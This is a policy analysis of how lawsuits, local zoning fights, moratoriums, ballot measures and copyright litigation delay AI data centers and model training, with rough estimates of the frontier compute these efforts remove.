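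Lawsuits explain the timing less well. The Congressional Research Service found that federal courts have historically heard 100 to 150 NEPA cases a year, so complaints about them were decades old. Manchin failed to pass a permitting bill in 2022. In 2024 he and a Republican colleague tried again with a bill that set a 150-day deadline for filing lawsuits, and it also failed.

Rising demand for electricity helps explain why the third attempt worked. Geman describes a country struggling to supply power for AI without raising household bills. Business groups, the fossil fuel and renewable industries and many unions all backed the law. But high energy prices had not been enough before. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, President Carter proposed an Energy Mobilization Board that could speed important energy projects past slow agencies, and the House rejected it in 1980. The difference in 2026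 was probably the administration's hostility to wind and solar power, which gave some Democrats a reason to want permits that no president could take back. Even so, most Democrats in both chambers voted against the law.

The earlier reforms had mixed causes too. Fuel shortages helped the Alaskan pipeline, while Tellico, which had almost no economic case, owed its exemption to local politics. Lawsuits seem to have determined which rules Congress changed, and energy demand and political bargaining seem to have determined when it changed them. AI companies now account for part of that demand, so a campaign to slow them by attacking their power supply would face the coalition that has just won. Some opponents of BAAJA feared that it would speed up data center construction, as Lavelle (2026) reported in *Data center impact hotly contested in federal permitting fight*.

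### How long the openings lasted

The table lists seven legal openings that opponents used against energy projects and the year a court, an agency or Congress substantially narrowed each one.

| Legal opening | Appeared | First major use | Narrowed | Years of use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Width limit for pipelines on federal land | 1920 | 1970, Trans-Alaska | 1973 | 3 |
| Ban on federal projects that wipe out a species | 1973 | 1977, Tellico | 1978 | 1 |
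| Extra hearing procedures ordered by judges | Early 1970s | 1976, Vermont Yankee | 1978 | 2 |
| Local refusal to plan for reactor accidents | 1980 | 1983, Shoreham | 1987 | 4 |
| State refusal of water certificates | 1972 | 2016, Constitution gas pipeline | 2026 | 10 |
| Hearings at both steps of reactor licensing | 1954 | 1956, Fermi reactor near Detroit | 1992 | 36 |
| NEPA suits over what a study left out | 1970 | 1970, Trans-Alaska | 2025 | 55 |

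The last column gives the number of years between an opening's first major use and its narrowing, and the median is four. An opening could go unnoticed for decades, as the width limit did for fifty years, and then be closed almost as soon as someone used it to stop an important project. The four short-lived openings all threatened to stop a project or an industry outright. NEPA suits and reactor hearings lasted far longer, and they usually delayed projects and made them more expensive but did not let opponents veto them. They also had many users. Hikers, tribes, rival companies and neighbours all relied on NEPA, so Congress would have offended many people by closing off those suits.

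State water certificates don't fit this pattern well. New York blocked the Constitution pipeline by denying it a certificate, and states kept this power for another ten years, though a 2020 regulation weakened it for a time. Unlike a group of protesters, states have defenders in Congress.

Seven cases are too few for a firm rule, and choosing the "first major use" takes some judgement. The table also includes only legal openings that were eventually narrowed, which makes them look shorter-lived than they are. For example, California's 1976 ban on new nuclear plants, which the Supreme Court upheld, was still in force more than forty years later.

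## Zoning, moratoriums and permit challenges against AI data centers

Building a data center on private land seldom requires federal approval, so NEPA rarely applies. The required approvals come mostly from local and state officials, and opponents can contest nearly all of them.

| Permission | Who usually decides | What opponents attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zoning or rezoning | City, township or county council | The vote, or the way the council held it |
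| Site plan and building permits | Planning commission, building office | Noise, height, distance from homes |
| Air permit for generators and gas turbines | State or local air agency | Emissions, or running without a permit |
| Water supply, sewer and stormwater | Water utility, state agency | Strain on local supplies |
| Grid connection | Electric utility, under state commission rules | Who pays for new lines and power plants |

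Zoning rules list what owners may build in each district. If data centers are on the list for a site, the developer can build "by right", and officials only check that the plans follow the rules. Otherwise the council has to vote to rezone the land, usually after a public hearing.

Connecting to the grid is often the slowest part of building a data center. *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers* (Gibbs, 2026) cites a finding by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory researchers that new connections commonly take four to seven years in areas with limited capacity. Many developers therefore plan to generate power on site by burning gas, which requires an air permit and gives neighbors another reason to object.

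The December 2026 permitting law should help developers get power lines sooner. But it does not change zoning rules, so states and towns will still decide whether developers may build on private land, as Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026) explain in *Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*. A Sierra Club lawyer challenging the gas plants planned for Meta's data center in Louisiana told them that the case relies heavily on state law.

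### How opponents use these permissions

Some neighbours sue over the procedure a council used to approve a project. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a plan for dozens of data centers on about 2,100 acres beside a Civil War battlefield, because Prince William County had not properly advertised the hearing. As in many NEPA cases, the flaw was procedural, so a council that still wants such a project can advertise and vote again, though voters may have elected a different council by then.

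Other opponents ask for a moratorium, a temporary halt on new permits or construction, which officials usually present as time to write rules. Counties and towns had adopted more than 54 moratoriums by spring 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, and many were short freezes while planners updated the zoning code. Some places have since done so before any developer proposed a project there. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists Independence County, Arkansas, which has a moratorium until 2031 and no specific project. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Minnesota.

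Air permits have slowed data centers less, at least where a company doesn't wait for them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a data center in Memphis in 2024 and powered it partly with gas turbines that had no air permits. The county health department treated the turbines as temporary equipment that needed none. The Southern Environmental Law Center photographed 35 turbines from the air, and in June 2025 it gave notice that it would sue on behalf of the NAACP. When the county issued a permit for 15 turbines two weeks later, xAI had been training models at the site for about a year. xAI then installed more turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data center, and the NAACP sued over those in 2026.

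Residents of Memphis had good reason to want pollution controls, and the permit gave them some, but the case came too late to slow xAI. The Environmental Protection Agency has also left less room for such challenges. In summer 2026, according to Liu and colleagues, it exempted off-grid power plants that serve a data center from some acid rain rules.

### Statewide pauses

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to pause large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a halt of up to a year on state environmental permits for new sites of 50 megawatts or more while regulators write standards for electricity, water and noise. The legislature had passed a broader moratorium, but Hochul's office said that bill needed more work (Izaguirre 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*).

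The order affects few of the industry's plans. Developers had 39 applications pending, but the New York and New Jersey market had only 657 megawatts in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. It is easier to win support for a pause in a state where few people depend on the industry.

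In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on data centers. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it had no exemption for a $550 million project that had local support in Jay, a town that had lost its mill. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Mills did not object to the moratorium itself.

Texas matters more to AI companies than New York or Maine. In August Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid connections for data centers and ordered an audit of the projects waiting for power. Gibbs reports that developers had proposed 30.2 gigawatts of new data center capacity in Texas by mid-September. A long pause would therefore affect about 46 times the capacity operating in New York and New Jersey.

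### The November 2026 votes

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers and favored limiting construction in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for large developments.

In 27 of the 40 results, voters approved measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them. In the other 13, they defeated measures that would have helped data centers or expressed support for them. The approved measures included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, all three in Maine. Some of the partial bans apply only to large sites.

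Liu and colleagues, writing for Bloomberg, give different figures, reporting that more than 40 measures to pause or restrict development passed, including at least 17 total bans. Their 17 equals Bonatesta's full and partial bans added together, so twelve of them were probably only partial. Their figure of more than 40 makes sense only if it includes the 13 measures that failed, since voters approved just 27 restrictions.

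The result was lopsided, but nine of the 40 measures were non-binding, and most of the others cover a single town or township, so a developer can build elsewhere. A larger effect seems most likely in Ohio, which has 11 of the 17 bans and, in the Columbus area, one of the country's biggest data center markets.

### Counting blocked projects

Most of the large figures in news stories about this opposition come from Data Center Watch. Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026* (2026) describes it as a project of 10a Labs, a company that researches AI and tests AI systems by attacking them. 10a Labs publishes summaries and sells the project-level data.

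Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* counts 48 projects, worth $156 billion, that residents, moratoriums or lawsuits blocked or delayed in 2025. The dollar figure covers only projects with a published price. Data Center Watch's lead analyst, Miquel Vila, told Egan (2026), in *Data Center Opposition Growing Across States*, that developers had cancelled 31 of the 48 and that the other 17 were delayed. Fortune gives a lower count of 25 cancellations for the same year.

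Combined dollar totals don't show the important difference between cancelled projects and delayed ones. Data Center Watch's first report, on the two years to early 2025, separated them. According to Exponent's (2025) summary, opponents had blocked $18 billion worth of projects and delayed another $46 billion, so delays made up about 72 percent of the total value.

The 2026 figures have a further problem:

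| Period | Projects | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter of 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| Sum of the two quarters | 120 | $198 billion |
| Half-year total, as Bloomberg reported it | 106 | $198 billion |

The quarterly figures appear in Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The quarterly dollar values add up to the half-year total of $198 billion, but the quarterly project counts add up to 14 more than the half-year count, probably because 14 projects ran into trouble in both quarters and the half-year count includes each of them once. In that case, the half-year dollar total should also be lower than the sum of the quarters, unless those 14 projects had no published price. The $198 billion may therefore include some projects twice. It should not be added to the $156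 billion from 2025 for the same reason, since a project that stalled in 2025 can be cancelled in 2026.

Egan, writing for the market research firm Industrial Info Resources, reports that developers had cancelled or put on hold 186 American projects with start dates between 2025 and 2027, worth $97.7 billion. That is almost four times as many projects as Data Center Watch found for 2025, but less than two thirds of the value. The average project is worth about $3.3 billion on Data Center Watch's list and $0.5 billion on Industrial Info Resources' list. Data Center Watch may track mainly the largest projects, or it may use developers' announced totals, which can cover ten years of phased construction.

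It's also hard to know how many of these projects would otherwise have gone ahead. In February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate estimated that up to half of the world's data centers due that year could be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) listed power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition among the causes. The research firm SemiAnalysis objected that nearly all of the late capacity was in speculative, early-stage projects that no careful analyst had expected to open in 2026. The same doubt applies to Data Center Watch's list, because a landowner with no tenant and no power supply can announce a $10 billion campus, and blocking it does not reduce the world's computing by $10 billion.

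### Developers sue back

Developers have begun challenging the restrictions in court, often by claiming vested rights. This doctrine protects an owner who got valid permits and spent heavily in reliance on them before the rules changed.

Trenton, Ohio, changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers in an industrial district and approved a 250-megawatt project by the property company Prologis that December. On November 3, 2026, about 80 percent of voters backed a charter amendment that forbids data centers above 25 megawatts. Lawyers for residents then demanded that the city revoke the zoning certificate, and on November 12 Prologis sued the city in federal court. The company says it has already spent more than $42 million, according to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). The city says it will defend the case.

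In a similar North Carolina case, a state judge exempted a developer from Chatham County's one-year moratorium, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. The developer had proposed a 750-megawatt project and spent $11 million on it before the county imposed the moratorium in February 2026. The project was for cryptocurrency mining, so the moratorium wasn't aimed only at AI.

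Officials sometimes apply the old zoning rules to earlier applications without being sued. Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, tightened its zoning in October 2026, and a month later its planning commission approved a data center 5–0 because the developers had applied before the change.

Other developers challenge the moratorium itself as unconstitutional. In August 2026 DC Blox sued Nashville over a zoning moratorium that stopped it from building next to the city zoo, arguing that the city had singled it out. Another company sued Wixom, Michigan, the same month, and the property firm Thor Equities has a federal case against Urbana, Ohio, for rejecting its project. Judges usually give local governments wide discretion over land use, so these claims are harder to win than vested rights claims. But a developer may not need to win in court. Hill County, Texas, for example, dropped its moratorium after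 the company behind an $80 million project sued. Daniel Metzger of Columbia Law School said in Heatmap's *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim* (2026) that such suits are fairly cheap for developers and costly for local governments.

Developers can also sue to wear down their opponents, as obstruction litigants do. A county with a small legal budget can be easier to wear down than a pipeline company. Fortune reports that construction of a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after locals voted against it. The developer had sued the township for refusing to rezone the land, and the township settled. Oracle and OpenAI plan to use the site.

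Developers are also offering communities more. Amazon has stopped circulating the non-disclosure agreements that kept its plans secret from residents. Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, told Liu and colleagues that he expects companies to pay for things people can see, such as paved roads, a school or a ballpark. Where that spending wins residents over, opposition makes a site more expensive but doesn't block it.

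### A halt tied to AI safety

Few of these disputes concern AI catastrophe, though a bill in Congress is the exception. Most opponents worry about electricity bills, water, noise and farmland, and would also object to a steel mill that used as much power.

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Its opening findings quote warnings from AI scientists and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". The bill would immediately stop work on new AI data centers and upgrades to existing ones, even where construction has begun. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with liquid-cooled equipment or very high-power server racks, even if it is not used for AI.

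The halt would end only when Congress passed one or more further laws that expressly ended it and met these conditions:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to make sure that they are safe and do not threaten health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the gains from AI, and policies are in place to prevent it from displacing them.
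- New data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They create union jobs, and the affected communities can reject them.

The conditions for ending the halt are poorly suited to AI safety. Even if Congress created a strict AI safety regulator, the halt would continue until Congress had also dealt with job losses and electricity bills. Yet the safety condition is narrow, because it applies only to products before release. A company that trains the most capable models could train a dangerous one in an existing data center and use it internally without approval.

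The bill would try to limit displacement, the movement of a blocked activity to another place, firm or method, which none of the local bans can do. It would forbid exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws, which today means practically every country. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, cited by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the United States hosts about 74.5 percent of the world's computing performance in large AI chip clusters and China 14.1 percent. A halt would therefore freeze growth where most of the capacity is, but China could keep building with its own chips. Davis Wright Tremaine says the bill is widely viewed as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

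### The effect on frontier compute

Leaving aside any downsides for safety advocates who join these campaigns, their value for slowing AI depends on how much compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) they remove.

Opposition hasn't stopped the overall growth in data center construction, though construction might have grown even faster without it. Spending on American data center construction reached $81.5 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025 (Guckes and Bell, *Data Center Report*, 2026). The property firm CBRE (2026) found a record 7,481 megawatts under construction in the eight main North American markets. JLL's *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (2026) reports a further 28 gigawatts that the largest companies are building for themselves.

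IIR News Intelligence (2026) counts 2,441 American data centers, worth $2.48 trillion, due to start construction between January 2026 and December 2028. Opponents blocked or delayed $198 billion of projects in the first half of 2026, equal to 8 percent of that total. As a rough estimate, the share would reach 48 percent if they kept up the same pace for all three years. That seems high, but TechSpot reports that the projects affected in the second quarter amounted to more than half of the large developments Data Center Watch began tracking in that period.

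The next step is to allow for displacement. If opponents affect a share s of the capacity the industry planned, and the industry can't replace a fraction u of that share in time, the missing fraction is L = s × u. If total compute would otherwise double every year, roughly as fast as the largest companies' spending is growing, an industry missing a fraction L of its compute is log₂(1 / (1 − L)) years behind.

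| Share of plans affected | Share of that not replaced in time | Missing compute | Time lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 20% | 1.6% | 8 days |
| 48% | 20% | 10% | 53 days |
| 48% | 50% | 24% | 4.8 months |
| 48% | 100% | 48% | 11 months |

The 20 percent comes from the earlier illustration of how a lawsuit causes delay, and it's a guess here too. The table overstates the loss because it counts every late project as permanently lost. It also leaves out existing data centers, which nobody has proposed to close and which make the true loss somewhat smaller.

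The first two rows fit the evidence better than the last two. Many of the blocked projects were speculative, and others were waiting years for a grid connection anyway. The column *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) cites an estimate that half of the data centers due in 2026 will be late, in large part because of access to electricity. Vested rights also protect many of the projects already under way. According to JLL, tenants who sign now are contracting for space in 2028, so a ban that voters passed in November 2026 would mostly affect compute that would not have been available until 2028 or later.

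Some capacity also seems to be moving abroad. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026), North America's share of the power in newly proposed giant data centers fell from 80 percent in 2025 to 64 percent in the first half of 2026, while the share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14 to 21 percent. Uptime attributes the latter increase to more announcements of gigawatt-scale campuses, and American opposition may have had little to do with it. But the global total stayed near its 2025 level, which is consistent with displacement.

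The effect could be larger than estimated. The estimate leaves out projects that developers never proposed because they expected a fight. Pennsylvania, Texas and Virginia together have about 87 gigawatts of proposed capacity, and a long statewide halt in all three would be much harder to avoid than a township ban. Liu and colleagues report that newly elected governors in at least nine states, including Texas and Georgia, campaigned on pauses or restrictions. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports that 71 percent of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier.

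Frontier developers may not feel the average effect. They can outbid other customers for the remaining sites and move chips from serving users to training new models, so a general shortage would probably hurt smaller firms first. But the largest training runs need hundreds of megawatts at one site or a few closely linked ones, and only a small number of sites can provide that soon. If opponents happened to stop one of those, a single company might lose months. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of the blocked projects a frontier developer was counting on, and without one the range in the table can't be narrowed much.

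## Copyright lawsuits over training data

Copyright lawsuits against AI companies concern the writing, pictures and music that developers train their models on. Authors, news outlets and music labels have filed dozens of these suits. They usually start after the training is over, whereas town councils can stop a data center before construction begins.

Most complaints begin by arguing that copying a work into a training dataset infringes copyright, even if nobody ever reads the copy. Some owners also object to the source, because several developers downloaded books from pirate libraries. Others object to outputs, such as a chatbot's answer that repeats a news article almost word for word. A developer can delete a pirate library or filter its chatbot's answers without changing how it trains models, so only the claim about training copies threatens the training method.

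American developers defend against these lawsuits with fair use, the doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of the work the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. A transformative use, one that serves a different purpose from the original, helps the defendant on the first factor. Fair use is a defense, so the developer has to prove it.

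### Two judges in San Francisco

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on training within two days of each other. Both developers won on that point, but the judges' reasons are hard to reconcile.

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic over the books used to train its model Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It had also bought huge numbers of print books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup held that training was fair use because the model learns from the books to write something different. He also held that scanning purchased books was fair use, but that keeping pirated books in a permanent "central library" was not.

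IPWatchdog (2025) reported that Alsup weighed one fair use factor, the expressive nature of the books, against Anthropic for every use, including training. He accepted that the company needed to copy whole books to train on them. He did not accept this for the pirated library, because Anthropic had set out to collect every book it could find and kept titles it had decided not to train on.

The authors also argued that Claude would flood the market with competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison because a model lets one person produce any number of competing books with little time or effort. He thought this "market dilution" would defeat fair use in many cases. Meta still won, because the thirteen authors who sued it offered almost no evidence of dilution. Chhabria said his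 ruling showed only that these authors had argued their case badly, not that Meta's training was lawful.

An author with good evidence of lost sales might therefore win before Chhabria and lose before Alsup. Neither ruling binds any other judge.

### The first appeal ruling

A higher court ruled on AI training for the first time on September 29, 2026, in a case that began in 2020. Ross Intelligence, a startup founded by three students, had built a search engine for legal research. It needed examples of good answers to legal questions, so it hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos. The contractor's writers took many of the questions from the headnotes in Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Headnotes are short summaries of the legal points in a court's opinion.

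In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, largely refused to decide the case without a trial in 2023, then changed his mind. His February 2025 ruling was the first by an American court on fair use and AI training, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. He held that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, agreed. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, describes the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for much the same purpose as Westlaw and to compete with it directly.

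Lawyers disagree about how far the Third Circuit's ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* reaches. Ross's program was not generative AI. It only returned passages from existing court opinions, whereas Claude and ChatGPT write new text. The appeals court stressed the difference, but copyright lawyers expect to test the reasoning in the pending generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of a rights holders' group in its title. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court for misapplying merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea, as is probably true of a one-sentence summary of a legal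 rule.

Thomson Reuters' lawsuit stopped Ross long before any judge ruled against the company. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Ross shut its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the litigation. This is the clearest example of a copyright suit ending an AI product, but Ross was a startup that ran out of money while Thomson Reuters could afford to continue.

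### The New York Times against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, saying they had copied millions of its articles. Other publishers and authors have brought similar claims in the same Manhattan court. By November 2026, both sides had asked the judge to decide fair use without a trial, but he had not yet ruled, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

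The publishers are asserting 10.8 million works. OpenAI would owe $8.1 billion at the legal minimum of $750 a work and $1.62 trillion at the maximum of $150,000. Its liability may be far smaller, because the Copyright Act counts all the parts of a compilation as one work. In 2010 the appeals court for New York applied that rule to the songs on an album, but six years later it allowed separate awards for songs that the owners had also sold individually. If a judge treated each day's newspaper as one work, a paper with 20 years of daily issues would have about 7,300 works, however many articles they contained.

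The Justice Department sided with OpenAI and Microsoft, telling the judge in the New York Times case that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability (Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The publishers replied that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles (Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. Rijo reports that the foundation thinks training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't.

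How OpenAI got the articles may also be a problem for the company. In September 2026, lawyers on the publishers' side pointed to newly unsealed material about paywalls. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense*, expect the material to encourage more lawsuits and strengthen publishers in licensing talks. Even if the judge agreed with the publishers about the paywalls, OpenAI could respond by paying for access.

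### What Anthropic paid

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial in December 2025 over the pirated library, but the company settled for $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright settlement in the United States. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, gave final approval on July 20, 2026.

Anthropic settled a case it had partly won because of statutory damages, which American law allows for each infringed work without proof of actual loss. They run from $750 to $30,000 a work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, regardless of the number of copies. Owners who registered a work too late can't claim them, which shrank the class. According to Publishers Weekly, a book qualified only if it had a standard identifying number and its owner had registered it by certain deadlines. Many of the seven million files were also duplicates or not books.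 That left 482,460 titles, about 7 percent of the files.

The table compares the possible totals for those titles with the roughly $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public in November 2026, according to the Associated Press.

| Basis | Per book | Total | Share of the share offering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal minimum | $750 | $0.36 billion | 0.4% |
| Settlement | about $3,100 | $1.5 billion | 2% |
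| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion | 18% |
| Maximum for willful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion | 89% |

Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* calls the case "bet-the-company" litigation, which was accurate in 2025. Anthropic had just raised $13 billion, and the maximum statutory damages for even non-willful infringement would have used up all of it. The settlement was about four times the statutory minimum and 2 percent of the maximum for willful infringement. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) put the potential damages higher, in the hundreds of billions, which would require well over a million qualifying books.

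The settlement did not require Anthropic to pause or retrain anything. Anthropic agreed to destroy the files from two pirate libraries and any copies made from them. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), from the authors' lawyers, reports that Anthropic certified it had not used those files in any commercial model, although ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) describes the payment as being for pirated copies used to train Claude. The authors gave up only claims about past conduct and kept any claims about outputs. Anthropic got no license for future training, but under Alsup's ruling it doesn't need one for books it buys. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, notes that the deal does not affect training on lawfully acquired books.

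Large payouts will attract more suits. The judge awarded the authors' lawyers more than $101 million, and some authors and publishers who left the class are suing Anthropic separately. In January 2026, a group of music publishers demanded about $3 billion over some 20,000 songs, the maximum of $150,000 per song. These suits give AI developers a strong reason to avoid pirate sites.

### Why judges rarely stop the copying

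A judge who rejects a fair use defense still has to choose a remedy. Federal courts apply the eBay v. MercExchange test in copyright cases as well as patent cases, so an owner who wants a permanent injunction must first show an injury that money can't repair.

Plaintiffs in training cases have trouble showing the irreparable harm that an injunction requires. To defeat fair use, an owner wants to prove that a market for training licenses exists and that the developer destroyed sales in it. The same evidence implies a price, and damages can repair a loss that has a price. Owners who refuse to license at any price have a better argument, and so do authors who rely on market dilution, because nobody can easily calculate how much income one novelist loses to a flood of machine-written novels. But the judge would weigh that loss against an injunction's effect on a product with hundreds of millions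 of users. An order to leave the novelist's books out of the next dataset would be much easier to justify than an order to stop training.

In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee denied music publishers a preliminary injunction against Anthropic's use of their lyrics in training, partly because they could not define which works the order would cover and partly because they had not shown irreparable harm. Anthropic had already agreed to keep filters that stop Claude from reciting the lyrics, which addressed the publishers' complaint about outputs but did not restrict training.

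The New York Times was itself a defendant in New York Times v. Tasini (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that the paper and other publishers had infringed freelance writers' copyrights by putting their articles in electronic databases. The Court added that its ruling did not automatically require an injunction and that the parties could agree on a license. The Times removed many freelance articles, the databases stayed open, and the writers' class settlement took more than a decade to complete.

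Destruction is the harshest remedy. The Copyright Act lets a judge order that infringing copies be destroyed, along with equipment used to make them, such as printing plates. In its complaint, the Times asked for the destruction of every GPT model and training set that incorporates its work. Privacy and consumer agencies have ordered companies to delete models, but none of the copyright cases described here has produced such an order.

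A judge could order a model destroyed on two grounds. If users can extract an article the model has memorized, the model itself might be an infringing copy. Otherwise it might count as equipment for making copies, like printing plates. On either ground, the judge could choose a milder remedy. GPT-4 was the main model at issue when the New York Times sued, but OpenAI had replaced it in ChatGPT by spring 2025. Destroying it now would not delay AI development unless the order also covered newer models trained on the same data.

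Waiting also costs AI companies less than it cost pipeline builders. The companies keep training and selling throughout a copyright case, so the cost of delay falls on the plaintiffs. In *Bartz*, two years passed between the complaint and the final settlement, and in the Times case nearly three years have passed without a ruling on fair use.

### Europe and Britain

Ellen expected the clearest violations in the European Union, but European judges have since disagreed with one another about most of the law involved.

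EU law has no general fair use doctrine, but a 2019 directive contains an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose unless the owner has opted out. Opt-outs for online works should be machine-readable, such as an instruction to web crawlers in a site's code. The EU's AI Act also requires developers who sell general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting opt-outs.

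In December 2025, a Hamburg appeals court ruled against a photographer who had sued LAION, a nonprofit that compiled a huge list of images and captions for AI training. LAION had downloaded one of his pictures to check its caption, and the court applied the copyright exception for text and data mining. The photo agency's website had forbidden automated downloads in ordinary English, but the court held that this was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021.

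GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, did better in Munich a month earlier. It sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. The regional court concluded that the lyrics were stored in the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. It held that storing them was copying and that the exception did not cover it, because memorizing a song goes beyond analyzing it. The court ordered OpenAI to stop and to pay damages. The judgment was open to appeal.

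In London that same month, the photo agency Getty Images lost most of its case against Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the model was itself an infringing copy, which Stability had brought into the country by offering it there. Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument because she found that the model did not store Getty's pictures. She found a limited infringement of Getty's trademark in images that reproduced its watermark, and she allowed Getty to appeal the copyright ruling.

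The Munich and London courts disagree about whether a model is itself a copy of the works it was trained on, and the answer affects how much copyright lawsuits can delay AI. Copyright is territorial, so if only the training copies infringe, a developer can train in a country that allows it and sell the finished model everywhere else. If the model is itself a copy, moving the training doesn't help, because a court can act wherever the model is offered. But the Munich ruling concerns memorized works, and OpenAI can remove duplicates from the data to reduce memorization and filter the model's answers. That would resolve the songwriters' complaint without stopping the training.

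Like Company v. Google is the first case on generative AI before the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. A Hungarian publisher complains that Google's chatbot Gemini reproduced its news articles in answers. Before the court rules, an adviser called an advocate general publishes an opinion, which the judges often follow but need not. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), dated November 3, treats the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on this publisher's articles. Szpunar addressed them anyway, warning that some of his views were provisional. He thinks training involves copying, and that the copyright exception for text and data mining generally covers it.

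Szpunar's advice on Gemini's answers is less favorable to Google. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini can infringe by getting past a paywall or by following an article's wording so closely that people needn't read the original. Anyone may still use the facts in the article. Szpunar also wrote of AI's wider consequences that "intellectual property law can only address a small fraction of those implications". No judgment had come by late November.

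If the court follows him, European publishers will be able to charge for chatbot answers that replace their articles, but will have to opt out to keep those articles out of training. Opt-outs do reduce the data available for training. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that restrictions on web crawlers fully covered more than a quarter of the most important sources in one widely used training dataset, though only about 5 percent of its text. Many website owners had added these restrictions within a year, without suing anyone.

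### A price or a halt

Three of the four tests of delay already go against anyone trying to slow training. The fourth is the remedy, and lawyers and activists disagree about whether it would require developers to pay or to stop training.

Some rights holders have licensed their work to AI companies, which suggests that copyright lawsuits may lead to payment for training data rather than stop AI development. OpenAI reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, more than $250 million over five years. The Times licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025 while still suing OpenAI. Chhabria, the judge most sympathetic to authors, thought it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against the companies would stop the technology. He wrote that if the companies need the books as much as they say, they will find a way to pay for them.

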